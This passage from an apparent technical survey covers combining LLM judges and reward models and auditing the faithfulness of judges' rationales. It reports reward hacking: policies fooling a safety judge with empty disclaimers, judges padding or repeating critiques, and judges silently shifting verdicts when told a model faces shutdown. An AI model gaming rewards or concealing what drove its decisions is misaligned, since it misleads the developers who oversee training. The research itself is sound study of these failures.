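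R² can be low for a plain mean whose scores are consistently too high or too low, even if they rank responses well. In the forum post, the mean had an average squared error of 5.36, compared with 3.06 for the neural network. A method that matched the network but scored every response 1.5 points higher would have nearly the same error as the mean.

The linear regression also suggests that separate weights add little. Sprejer and colleagues describe it as correcting only the level and scale of either the combined mean or a single judge's score. If the 0.544 comes from the corrected mean, fitting a separate curve for each of the ten judges added only about 0.03.

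Much of the remaining error came from the labels. The aggregator's input didn't identify which persona had given a score, so it couldn't predict differences in taste. Using the average score of all 14 personas as the label raised the additive model's R² to 0.695.

### The weak influence of the safety judges

The forum post also includes partial-dependence plots, which show how the additive model responds to each judge. For judge $k$ and a chosen score $v$, the plotted value is

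$$\mathrm{PD}_k(v)=\mathbb{E}\big[f_\theta(v,\,s_{-k})\big]$$

where $s_{-k}$ stands for the other nine scores. In other words, the researchers set one judge's score to $v$ for every response, left the other scores alone and averaged the model's predictions.

The curves rose steadily for relevance, reasoning, conciseness and style. For harmlessness, privacy and bias they were flat or moved up and down, so a better safety score could leave the prediction unchanged or even lower it. The later paper also ranks harmlessness among the least influential judges. This only partly confirms the finding, because that paper used a different set of ten judges and its importance measure reflects how certain it is that a judge has an effect, not how large the effect is.

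One possible reason is that most responses to everyday prompts are safe, so the aggregator had few examples from which to learn how much to penalise unsafe ones. The personas may also have given safety little weight. The plots can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a policy trained against this aggregator would face almost no penalty for unsafe responses, and response A from the opening example would win. Faustino suggests adding a fixed rule, such as a threshold, on top of the learned aggregator, but the team didn't test one.

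### Whether many judges cancel each other's biases

Faustino also expects the biases of enough independent judges to cancel out. The word "independent" is essential here. Suppose each of $K$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big)$$

Averaging ten judges with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to a tenth of a single judge's. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55 of a single judge's, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share. If every judge adds half a point for length, the average is also half a point higher, even with a thousand judges. The same limit applies to ensembles of reward models trained on the same data.

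There is good evidence of shared biases. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained one model to predict 19 qualities and found that most predictions correlated strongly with verbosity. Fein and colleagues likewise found a preference for confident wording in all five of their scalar models.

The high agreement between judges on attributes in Cao and colleagues' data doesn't prove that they make the same mistakes, because judges also agree when they are right. In Sprejer and colleagues' results, the mean beat the best single judge, but this doesn't prove that errors cancel. Each judge scored a different quality, so the mean may have done better just by covering more of what the personas cared about. A direct test would compare each judge with human labels and measure how often their errors coincide,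 which neither study did.

Sprejer and colleagues tested distorted judges, for example by making their scores more generous or more severe. The plain mean's R² fell by up to 40%, while the learned aggregators stayed fairly stable. These distortions preserved the order in which each judge ranked the responses, so a fitted curve can undo them, but it can't correct a judge that ranks bad responses above good ones.

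### Weights set for each prompt

Safety matters more in a question about mixing medicines than in a request for a birthday poem. Wang and colleagues built this into their reward model, ArmoRM, with a gating network, a small network that reads the prompt and outputs a weight for each quality. The final score is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k g_k(x)\,\big(s_k(x,y)-\lambda_k\,s_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big)$$

where $g_k(x)$ is the weight of quality $k$ for prompt $x$, and $s_k(x,y)$ is the predicted score of response $y$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For the medicines question, the gate might put 0.7 on safety and choose B, and for the poem it might put 0.7 on helpfulness and choose A.

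The second term in the brackets corrects for verbosity. Non-negative weights can't cancel a bias that nearly all the scores share, so the researchers subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each score. They choose the multiplier $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score is uncorrelated with verbosity across UltraFeedback. This removes the correlation only on average, so the correction can still penalise a long answer to a question that needs one.

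The researchers first froze an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model and fitted a linear layer to ratings of 19 qualities from eight datasets. They then trained only the gate, using the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets. The gate learned which prompts call for safety from the responses people preferred, so nobody had to specify those prompts.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the model it started from. It gained most on difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), and lost a little on ordinary chat. But ArmoRM was also trained on additional ratings and preference pairs. The comparison does not include a version that combines the same 19 scores with fixed weights, so it is unknown how much the gate contributed.

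*reward-lens (2026)* looks for the gate's effect inside the network. In a Skywork scalar model, the score difference between two responses typically reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM this happened earlier and at much more variable depths. The paper attributes this to the gate, although the two models also differ in training data.

### Weights set by targets

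When a policy trains against several rewards, the developer can set a target for each one and let training adjust the weights. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, write this as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;\; v_0(\pi)+\sum_k \mu_k\,\big(v_k(\pi)-\theta_k\big)$$

The policy $\pi$ is the model being judged, $v_k(\pi)$ is its average score on reward $k$, and $\theta_k$ is the target. In the versions that worked best, the main objective $v_0$ is to stay close to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Each $\mu_k$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as the weight on one reward and changes after each step:

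$$\mu_k\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\mu_k+\eta\,(\theta_k-v_k)\big)$$

Suppose the safety target is 0.7 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5. The weight on safety rises by 0.1 if the policy's average safety score is 0.5, and falls by 0.1, but never below zero, if the score is 0.9. Another version requires the policy to hit each target exactly. It allows negative weights, so going above the target lowers the reward.

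The targets come from proxy points, the reward values at which overoptimisation begins. A policy trained to aim for these values gains nothing by raising the reward beyond them.

In the experiment, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a GPT-2 policy to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a proxy for true quality, they averaged other automatic measures of text quality and diversity. Two constrained methods scored higher than ordinary PPO with tuned fixed weights, and the one with exact targets was slightly ahead at the end. They used ten preliminary runs to tune the fixed weights and ten to find the targets, so the comparison was fair in this respect. When training lasted three times as long, the constrained policy's quality was also more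 stable.

The method depends on accurate targets. When the targets were 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but levelled off lower. Setting them 10% too high led the policy to push the rewards past the point where they were useful, and quality fell. Targets also can't be found separately for correlated rewards, and estimating them jointly for the two rewards worked better.

Finding a proxy point requires some access to the true objective, which for a chatbot would usually mean new human ratings. The experiment also used only two rewards and a small model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization (2025)* adapts the method to a single learned reward model, so it keeps the stopping point but does not balance multiple criteria.

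### Weights that follow the policy's progress

More recent methods change the weights according to what the policy still has to learn. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and with clear steps. Their main method updates the weight of each objective in proportion to

$$w_k\,\exp\Big(\tau\;\nabla J_k\cdot\sum_j\nabla J_j\Big)$$

and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The gradient $\nabla J_k$ is the direction of change in the policy that would most improve objective $k$, and $\tau$ sets the speed. An objective gains weight if the policy still has much to learn about it, or if learning it also helps with the others.

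The policy quickly learned to be brief, and the weight on brevity fell from a third to about 0.2. With GRPO, the method reached the same average accuracy as fixed weights that favoured accuracy (83.6%), with responses of 650 tokens instead of 831. It helped less with two other models, which made more mistakes when their responses were shorter. Simple rules checked all three objectives, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would work with a fallible judge.

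Lu and colleagues also tried multiplying the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2 that grows when the policy finds a better trade-off. This factor leaves the relative weights unchanged, and it should have no effect under standard GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any factor the whole group shares. The small differences they report for GRPO may therefore be due to chance, unless their version skips that division.

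The weight of each criterion in a rubric can depend on $p$, the share of the policy's sampled responses that meet it. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory (2026)* describes DIVA, which weights a criterion by the variance of its verdicts, $p(1-p)$. *CompoWorld (2026)* gives more weight to criteria that the policy fails more often, in proportion to $\lambda+1-p$. The table compares these rules for eight responses and a rubric with four criteria, ignoring DIVA's small smoothing constant and setting $\lambda$ to 0.1.

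| Responses that meet the criterion | Weight by variance | Weight by failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 0% | 4% |
| 4 of 8 | 70% | 22% |
| 1 of 8 | 30% | 35% |
| 0 of 8 | 0% | 40% |

The 40% in the last row is wasted, because a criterion that all eight responses fail gives GRPO no training signal. Weighting by variance avoids this but doesn't account for how important each criterion is. If seven of eight responses meet a safety criterion and four of eight meet a formatting criterion, formatting gets more than twice the weight. A method called POW3R keeps the weights written in the rubric and multiplies them by a factor with upper and lower bounds.

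Adaptive weights don't reliably produce a better policy than fixed weights. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, trained Qwen3-8B with several methods and averaged the results over four benchmarks. GRPO with fixed rubric weights scored 54.77. Of three existing adaptive methods, SAW scored higher (57.42), but POW3R (52.98) and AMRP (52.21) scored lower.

The proposed method scored 63.02. It gives more weight to criteria that separate the current responses and less to criteria whose results correlate with the others, which reduces double counting. Most of its lead came from having the judge compare responses in pairs. It scored 57.86 when the judge scored each response separately, and 60.24 with pairwise comparisons but only the rubric's original weights. The same Qwen model was the judge in training and in the final evaluation, so we can't tell from these results whether the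 policies learned to exploit that judge.

### Rubrics that change during training

Weights can't help when good and bad responses meet all the same criteria. Ding and colleagues therefore train a rubric generator alongside the policy. They reward the generator for rubrics that separate the policy's current responses, cover different qualities, lead to useful revisions and stay close to a reference rubric. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric (2026)* instead pauses the policy's training to improve the rubrics when rewards stop varying.

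The reference rubric was important. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B as the policy, trained on medical questions from HealthBench. The first two tests are medical, and the last measures how often the policy follows instructions with several constraints.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
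| Changing rubrics, with a reference | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Changing rubrics, no reference | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without a reference, the changing rubrics still helped on the benchmark used for training, but the policy became worse than the untrained model on the other two. Fixed rubrics caused a similar decline, so changing the rubrics wasn't the cause. Only the combination of changing rubrics and a reference improved results on all three benchmarks. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once. They repeat Shan and Shao's warning about changing the policy and the rubric together, especially when both come from the same model.

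### When changing weights can be exploited

Changing the weights during training limits overoptimisation if each reward loses its weight when it stops tracking quality. Moskovitz and colleagues use an outside measure of quality to set their targets at that point. Methods that adjust weights using only the judge's own verdicts lack such a measure. For example, if a policy learns to satisfy the safety judge with an empty disclaimer, the safety score reaches its target, the weight on safety falls, and the policy can then optimise for helpfulness at the expense of real safety.

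Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found that judges often give this kind of undeserved credit. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. The researchers also took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%.

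Changing a criterion's weight can't fix errors in how the judge applies it. Giving more weight to the criteria that the policy fails can even make the problem worse, because a criterion that the policy has learned to fake appears to be met and so gets less weight. Fan and Yoon measure failures in a separate grading pass, which helps only if that pass doesn't make the same mistakes. They also rewrite vague criteria and give credit only for content that the response contains and supports.

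The method limits how far the weights can move. Each criterion belongs to one of four levels of severity. A criterion gains weight when the policy fails it more often than average, but never enough to overtake one at a more severe level. For example, if the base weights of neighbouring levels differ by at least a factor of two, no weight can more than double or fall by more than half. The complete method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over GRPO with a fixed judge, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the changing weights.

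Weighting schemes also differ in whether the policy can influence the weights. ArmoRM's gate takes only the prompt as input, so a policy can't change the weights by changing its response. It can still exploit a prompt that the gate weights wrongly, such as a dangerous request phrased as a chemistry exercise. Variance-based weights are computed from the policy's outputs. If all the policy's responses fail a difficult criterion, that criterion drops out of the reward, and the policy gets no signal to improve on it.

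Changing the weights also makes overoptimisation harder to notice. A policy that always produces responses like A receives a reward of 0.55 when safety has a weight of 0.7, and 0.75 when helpfulness has that weight. The reward rises by 0.20 although the policy hasn't changed, so developers need to track progress with a separate score for each criterion or with a fixed set of weights.

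## What scores and written reasons reveal about a verdict

GPT-4's verdict on the bond question was reasonable, but its rationale contained a mistake. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes a similar case, in which a judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge wrote that both were factually correct, praised answer A for its structure and chose A. The human critique also favoured A, but the reason it gave was that answer B contained historical errors.

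A rationale is readable if a person can follow it, faithful if the reasons it gives produced the verdict, and sound if those reasons are true and important enough to justify the verdict. The French Revolution rationale is readable but unsound, though it may be faithful, since the judge may have chosen A for its structure. If the judge had picked A for its length and then written about B's historical errors, the rationale would have been sound but unfaithful. A scalar reward model gives no reasons, so people have to infer them by testing the model or examining its network.

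### Explaining a single number

The most direct way to test what affects a score is to change one thing in a response and score it again. Both versions answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary offset in a Bradley-Terry model's scores cancels out in the difference between them.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose reasons for a scalar model's preferences, and tested each reason with two edits. If the proposed reason is that the winning response gives a concrete example, adding an example to the losing response should raise its score, and removing the example from the winning response should lower its score. A reason passes only if both scores move as predicted. The researchers then used DPO to train the language model to prefer reasons that had passed.

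For one reward model, this training raised the pass rate from 32.3% to 48.4%, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o's reasons. The best explainers for the other two reward models reached 41.4% and 45.3%. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25% of reasons would pass. The explainers therefore found real influences on the score, but more than half of their plausible reasons failed at least one test.

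Some of those failures may come from the edits. A language model that removes an example may also tidy the grammar, which changes the score for an unrelated reason. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. Suppose a response with an example scores 2.0, a rewrite without the example scores 1.9, and a second rewrite that restores it scores 2.5. Comparing the original with the first rewrite puts the example's effect at only 0.1, but the tidier grammar also affects that difference. Both rewrites have tidied grammar, so the difference of 0.6 between them is a better estimate of the example's effect.

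Controlled edits can only test a feature that somebody has thought of. Token attribution instead assigns part of the score to every token in the response. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) defines the contribution of token $i$ as

$$I_i=R(E)-R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing})$$

where $E$ is the response as the reward model represents it, and $E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}$ is the same response with token $i$ replaced by a padding token. If a response scores 2.0, and 1.4 with the word "not" blanked out, then "not" contributes 0.6.

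This method can miss words that have the same effect. Suppose a response contains both "sorry" and "apologies", and either word raises the score by 1 but having both adds nothing more. Blanking out just one doesn't change the score, so both appear to contribute nothing. Shapley values solve this by averaging a token's contribution over every combination of the other tokens, which gives each word 0.5. This takes much more computation. The three tokens in "I like apples", an example from *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025), have eight possible combinations. Twenty tokens have more than a million, so practical methods have to estimate the values. Both methods show which words affect the score but not why. A high value for "unfortunately" could mean that the model rewards sympathy, or just a formal tone.

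Researchers can also examine a judge's hidden states with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from them. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes to predict human preferences from the hidden states of 50 language-model judges. They read each judge's verdict directly from the probabilities it gave the possible answers. On a benchmark where the worse response looks better on the surface, the verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the probes.

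Much of that difference may come from length, since always choosing the shorter response would score 79.9% on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The networks therefore contained information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect. The probes' advantage was much smaller on benchmarks where length is only weakly related to quality, and on JudgeBench they did no better than verdicts averaged over both orders.

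A successful probe doesn't show that the judge used the information the probe found, so Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited the hidden states of 41 judges. Edits could typically change the verdict starting 58% of the way through the layers, but the verdict could not be read from the hidden states until 91%. The researchers also compared the results of a common attribution method with the effects of removing parts of the network. The correlation was only 0.31, so an attribution map can highlight the wrong parts.

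A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts in a model's hidden states without a predefined list of concepts. It represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and ideally each feature corresponds to something a person can name. *SAFER* (2025) used this method to find safety-related features in a scalar reward model, and tested them by corrupting and cleaning the preference data. Such tests can show that a feature matters for safety, but people still have to interpret the feature and may name it incorrectly.

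### Using a model's internal features as the reward

Probes can also act as the judge. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used them to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own factual errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro first labelled claims in Gemma's answers with the help of web search. Two probes were trained on these labels, one to locate claims and the other to estimate the probability that a claim was false. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and the reward multiplied this score by ratings for clarity and relevance.

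The reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by changing its own hidden states. It could still learn wording that misled the probes. Each reward was easy to interpret as the estimated probability that a retraction or correction had fixed the error, but a probe doesn't show how the estimate was produced.

The finished system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, and each reward cost about a ninetieth as much as querying Gemini. Only 10 percentage points of the reduction came from the policy making fewer errors in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer, which made later errors less likely, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The untrained model made about 31% fewer false claims with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. Training and choosing the best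 of 32 candidate corrections therefore account for only about half of the improvement.

### Correct verdicts with flawed reasons

Judges that write rationales are easier to read, but their reasons are often unsound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators on the HelpSteer3 dataset, and counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from the human one. Typically, 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. The share was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. Some of these critiques may have contained valid reasons that the annotators didn't mention. Gemini 2.5 Pro measured the similarity, and its results matched hand labels 92% of the time in a check on 49 critiques.

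Guessing could explain much of the problem. Suppose a judge finds a sound reason for some pairs and guesses on the others. Half of the guesses are right, so there are as many lucky guesses as wrong verdicts. If the judge's accuracy is $a$, the share of its correct verdicts that are lucky guesses is

$$\frac{1-a}{a}$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 82.1% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, so this formula gives 22%, not far from the observed 26.1%. Mathematics problems usually have so many possible answers that a guess almost never succeeds, and the same researchers found that very few correct answers to such problems had invalid reasoning.

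GRPO with an outcome reward reinforces lucky guesses along with sound judgments. A shortcut such as choosing the longer response earns more reward than guessing if it is right more than half the time. The judge can therefore exploit its training reward by skipping careful checks that rarely change the verdict.

Three research teams have measured what happens to the reasons during outcome-only training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, divided each human rationale into separate points and matched them with the judge's reasons. No reason could match more than one point, so a judge couldn't get credit for several points with one vague remark. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the judge recovers:

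$$RC=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}$$

Here $S^{(k)}$ is the total matching score for comparison $k$, and $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human points. In one comparison, the user wanted short adverts for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly chose response B. o3's reasons included that response A broke the length limit and never named the product, and that B left out a required idea. These matched three of the four human points. The smaller o3-mini matched none, and its reasons included that B used emojis and described its own adverts as under 100 characters. The best of the 19 models tested averaged only about 0.4.

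Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the main reasons in a reference rationale:

$$\text{S-Corr}=\frac{\text{correct verdicts with a mismatched rationale}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}$$

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that write a list of criteria, decide which response is better on each one, and then give an overall verdict. The table shows results on HelpSteer3 before and after reinforcement learning with an outcome reward.

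| Study | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts | 74.1% | 75.5% |
| | Spurious correctness | 40.0% | 46.9% |
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| | Spurious correctness | 45.8% | 44.6% |
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | Correct verdicts | 72.8% | 74.9% |
| | Accuracy on individual criteria | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Rationale consistency | 25.1% | 21.1% |
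| | Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% |

In two of the studies, the verdicts improved while the written reasons got worse, except in the 8-billion-parameter judge. Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that outcome rewards rose almost identically whether or not they rewarded the reasons, so a developer who watches only the outcome reward would miss the decline in the reasons.

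Unsound reasons may also be a sign that a judge will work poorly in training. Lai and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a judge trained by reinforcement learning. Both were right on about 74% of HelpSteer3 pairs, but spurious correctness was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. A policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained against RRM-32B got worse even though its reward kept rising. Two judges aren't enough to show that the reasons caused the difference.

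### Rewarding sound reasons

The simplest remedy is to give the judge a bonus when its critique resembles a human one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{unreadable output}\\ 0 & \text{wrong verdict}\\ 1+\lambda\cdot\mathbb{1}[F_1>0.5] & \text{correct verdict}\end{cases}$$

The $F_1$ score combines precision, the share of the judge's points that match human ones, with recall, the share of human points that the judge's output covers. If the judge's output contains four points, the human's contains three and two match, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.67 and $F_1$ is 0.57, so the judge gets the bonus.

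Few datasets contain human critiques. The researchers had 36,255 examples with critiques and about 128,000 without, so they trained a second model, called MetaRM, to predict the reward. It reads the prompt, both responses and the judge's critique, and outputs a score. For a correct verdict on an example without a human critique, the reward is

$$R'=1+\max(0,\hat{R}_{\text{meta}}-1)$$

where $\hat{R}_{\text{meta}}$ is MetaRM's prediction. The judge is the policy here, and MetaRM is a scalar reward model that scores the judge's output. MetaRM gradually became less accurate when the researchers kept it fixed, because the judge's critiques changed during training. They therefore updated it at every step on examples with human critiques, which kept its accuracy high.

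Rewarding critiques raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports the higher average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores it lists. The judge's critiques used 4,436 different verbs and adjectives, compared with 1,633 for a judge rewarded only for outcomes. The researchers also trained a policy with each judge. Other language models rated the new judge's policy higher in 52.3% of comparisons and the other policy higher in 39.4%.

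The judge also learned to exploit these rewards. When the bonus depended only on recall, it wrote far too many points, since each extra point was another chance to match a human one. Using $F_1$ removed that incentive, but after longer training the judge began repeating the same critique, and its critique reward rose while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then had the model that measured similarity check for repetition first.

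Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the outcome reward by a rationale reward, so the judge needs both a correct verdict and matching reasons. The rationale reward is average precision, which gives more credit for putting the matching reasons first:

$$R=R_{\text{outcome}}\times\frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_k P@k\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{reason }k\text{ matches}]$$

$P@k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match the human's. Suppose the human gave four reasons. If the judge's first and third reasons match, its rationale reward is $(1+2/3)/4=0.42$. If only its fourth and fifth match, the reward is 0.16.

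A judge built on Qwen3-30B-A3B and trained with this reward reached 87.1% accuracy on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% for a judge trained in the same way but with an outcome-only reward. Rationale consistency rose from 25.1% before training to 37.2%. On creative writing, which had different annotators, it rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%, so much of the improvement may be specific to the training data.

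This reward has weaknesses too. When the researchers removed the outcome reward, the judge wrote reasons that matched the human ones but gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons. As with recall, extra reasons at the end of the list can raise the reward but can't lower it. The researchers didn't limit the number of reasons during training, though they don't report the judge padding its lists.

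R-Align uses a stricter rule, giving a reward of 1 only if the verdict is correct and the rationale matches a reference, and 0 otherwise. Compared with outcome-only training, this reduced the 14-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 46.9% to 29.2%. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 76.3% on HelpSteer3 and from 88.1% to 92.0% on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, but stayed at 65.7% on PPE Preference.

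The drop in spurious correctness may partly reflect the judge learning to explain its verdicts as Gemini 3 Pro does. Gemini wrote the reference rationales for both training and testing, and also decided whether the judge's test rationales matched them. This setup may also have lowered Gemini's own spurious correctness, which at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 was the lowest of any model tested.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues instead check each criterion separately. A frozen 4-billion-parameter model, the checker, sees the two responses and one criterion, but not the judge's other decisions or its overall verdict. On each criterion, the judge and the checker can both choose A, B or a tie. Part of the judge's reward is the share of criteria on which they agree:

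$$R_{\text{crit}}=\frac{\text{criteria on which judge and checker agree}}{\text{all criteria the judge wrote}}$$ Suppose the judge prefers A overall and says that A wins on all five of its criteria. If the checker agrees on only three, $R_{\text{crit}}$ is 0.6. This makes it costly for the judge to pick a winner first and then adjust every criterion to fit.

The complete method also uses reference rubrics to guide which criteria the judge writes. It raised accuracy on individual criteria to 65.8%, compared with 54.3% after outcome-only training, and raised the share of correct verdicts from 74.9% to 76.7%. Without the reference rubrics, accuracy on individual criteria was still 63.4%, but the judge's evaluations matched the human ones less well than before reinforcement learning. One possible explanation is that the judge, which writes its own criteria, moved towards ones that were easy to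 get right but less important.

All these methods reward text for matching other text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model that is given only the text can't distinguish real reasoning from a justification written afterwards. These rewards can therefore make a judge's reasons sounder without making them faithful to how it reached its verdict.

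### Whether the reasons produced the verdict

One way to test whether a judge's rationale is faithful is to change something irrelevant and see whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, using 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts. They labelled one response in each pair as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. In the table, "shift" is how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first response when it was labelled 2025 than when it was labelled 1950. "Mentioned" is the share of rationales that referred to the date.

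| Judge | Factual: shift | Factual: mentioned | Creative: shift | Creative: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift, 71 points on creative texts, and never mentioned the date. But the requested output format put the choice before the reason. If the judges followed that order, the written reason couldn't have produced the verdict. The results are therefore good evidence against trusting explanations written after the verdict, but weaker evidence about judges that reason first.

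*Context Over Content* provides evidence about judges that reason before giving a verdict. Researchers told judges that the model they were judging would be retrained or shut down if it scored low. In the worst case, the judges' detection of unsafe content fell by 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30%. The reasoning models never acknowledged the warning in their written reasoning, so a person reading it could not have seen what changed the verdicts.

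Checking whether a rationale mentions a cue is still an imperfect way to tell what influenced the verdict. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes noticing a cue from using it, because a judge can comment on a response's citations and still call a tie. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can also be faithful without naming the cue. For instance, a date label might lead a judge to look harder for outdated facts, and the facts it finds might decide the verdict. A rationale that mentioned only those facts would leave out part of the cause but still give reasons that affected the verdict.

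Explanations can also change when the verdict doesn't. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed judges pairs of summaries with true, false or meaningless labels about who had written them. The judges rewrote their explanations to fit the labels even when they chose the same summary. The researchers then required judges to write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, before scoring, and didn't let them edit the notes later. This made their verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to the labels. Some of that stability follows directly from the ban on editing, which can also lock in a judge's mistake.

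A more direct test is to remove the reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained themselves before the verdict with the same judges told to give only a verdict. On easy comparisons, consistency generally fell without reasoning. On hard ones, Qwen3-30B's results became 52% worse, while a few of the strongest models, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly. Apollo Research (2026) found a similar pattern when judges looked for failures in AI coding sessions. Extended thinking helped small judges but made almost no difference to the strongest ones. All the judges still had to write a detailed rationale, so this test didn't remove their reasoning completely.

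These results suggest that writing out reasons helps weaker judges reach their verdicts, whereas some strong judges can decide without it. The results don't show whether any particular reason affected the verdict. To test this, a researcher could change "B contains a calculation error" to "A contains a calculation error" and let the judge continue. The altered text mustn't name a winner, because the judge might copy that answer.

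*RFEval* (2026) applies this kind of test to models that solve problems rather than judge responses. It inserts faulty reasoning and counts a model as faithful if it either follows that reasoning to a wrong answer or openly corrects the mistake. A model that silently ignores the inserted reasoning and gives a different answer is unfaithful. Faithfulness therefore does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

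Developers could also reward faithfulness during training. *Why2Speak* (2026) does this for a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation:

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1+0.3\,\text{dep})$$

The term $\text{dep}$ is 1 if finishing the reasoning leads to a different decision from cutting it short, and 0 otherwise. A judge trained this way would receive a reward of 1.3 for a correct verdict that depended on its full reasoning, and 1 for a correct verdict that it would have reached even with the reasoning cut short. It could exploit this reward by arguing for the wrong response at first and switching near the end. It would also get no bonus on pairs where the right choice is obvious from the start.

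### When a score is easier to audit than an essay

Additive models are the easiest to audit for how much each criterion counted. In the earlier example with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, response A beat response B by 0.09 because it gained 0.21 from being more helpful and lost 0.12 from being less safe. This explanation is faithful because that sum determines the verdict. The additive aggregator's plots likewise showed that the safety judges had weak influence. The sum doesn't show whether the individual scores are sound, so if a language model produced the safety score of 0.4, somebody still has to check it.

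A score is easier to audit than a written explanation when a developer has a specific suspicion to test. To check whether a scalar reward model favours long answers, the developer can pad thousands of responses and measure how the scores change. The model gives the same response the same score each time, so the results are easy to compare. Checking thousands of written explanations would require another language model, which would introduce its own errors. A judge model might also have favoured length without mentioning it in its explanation.

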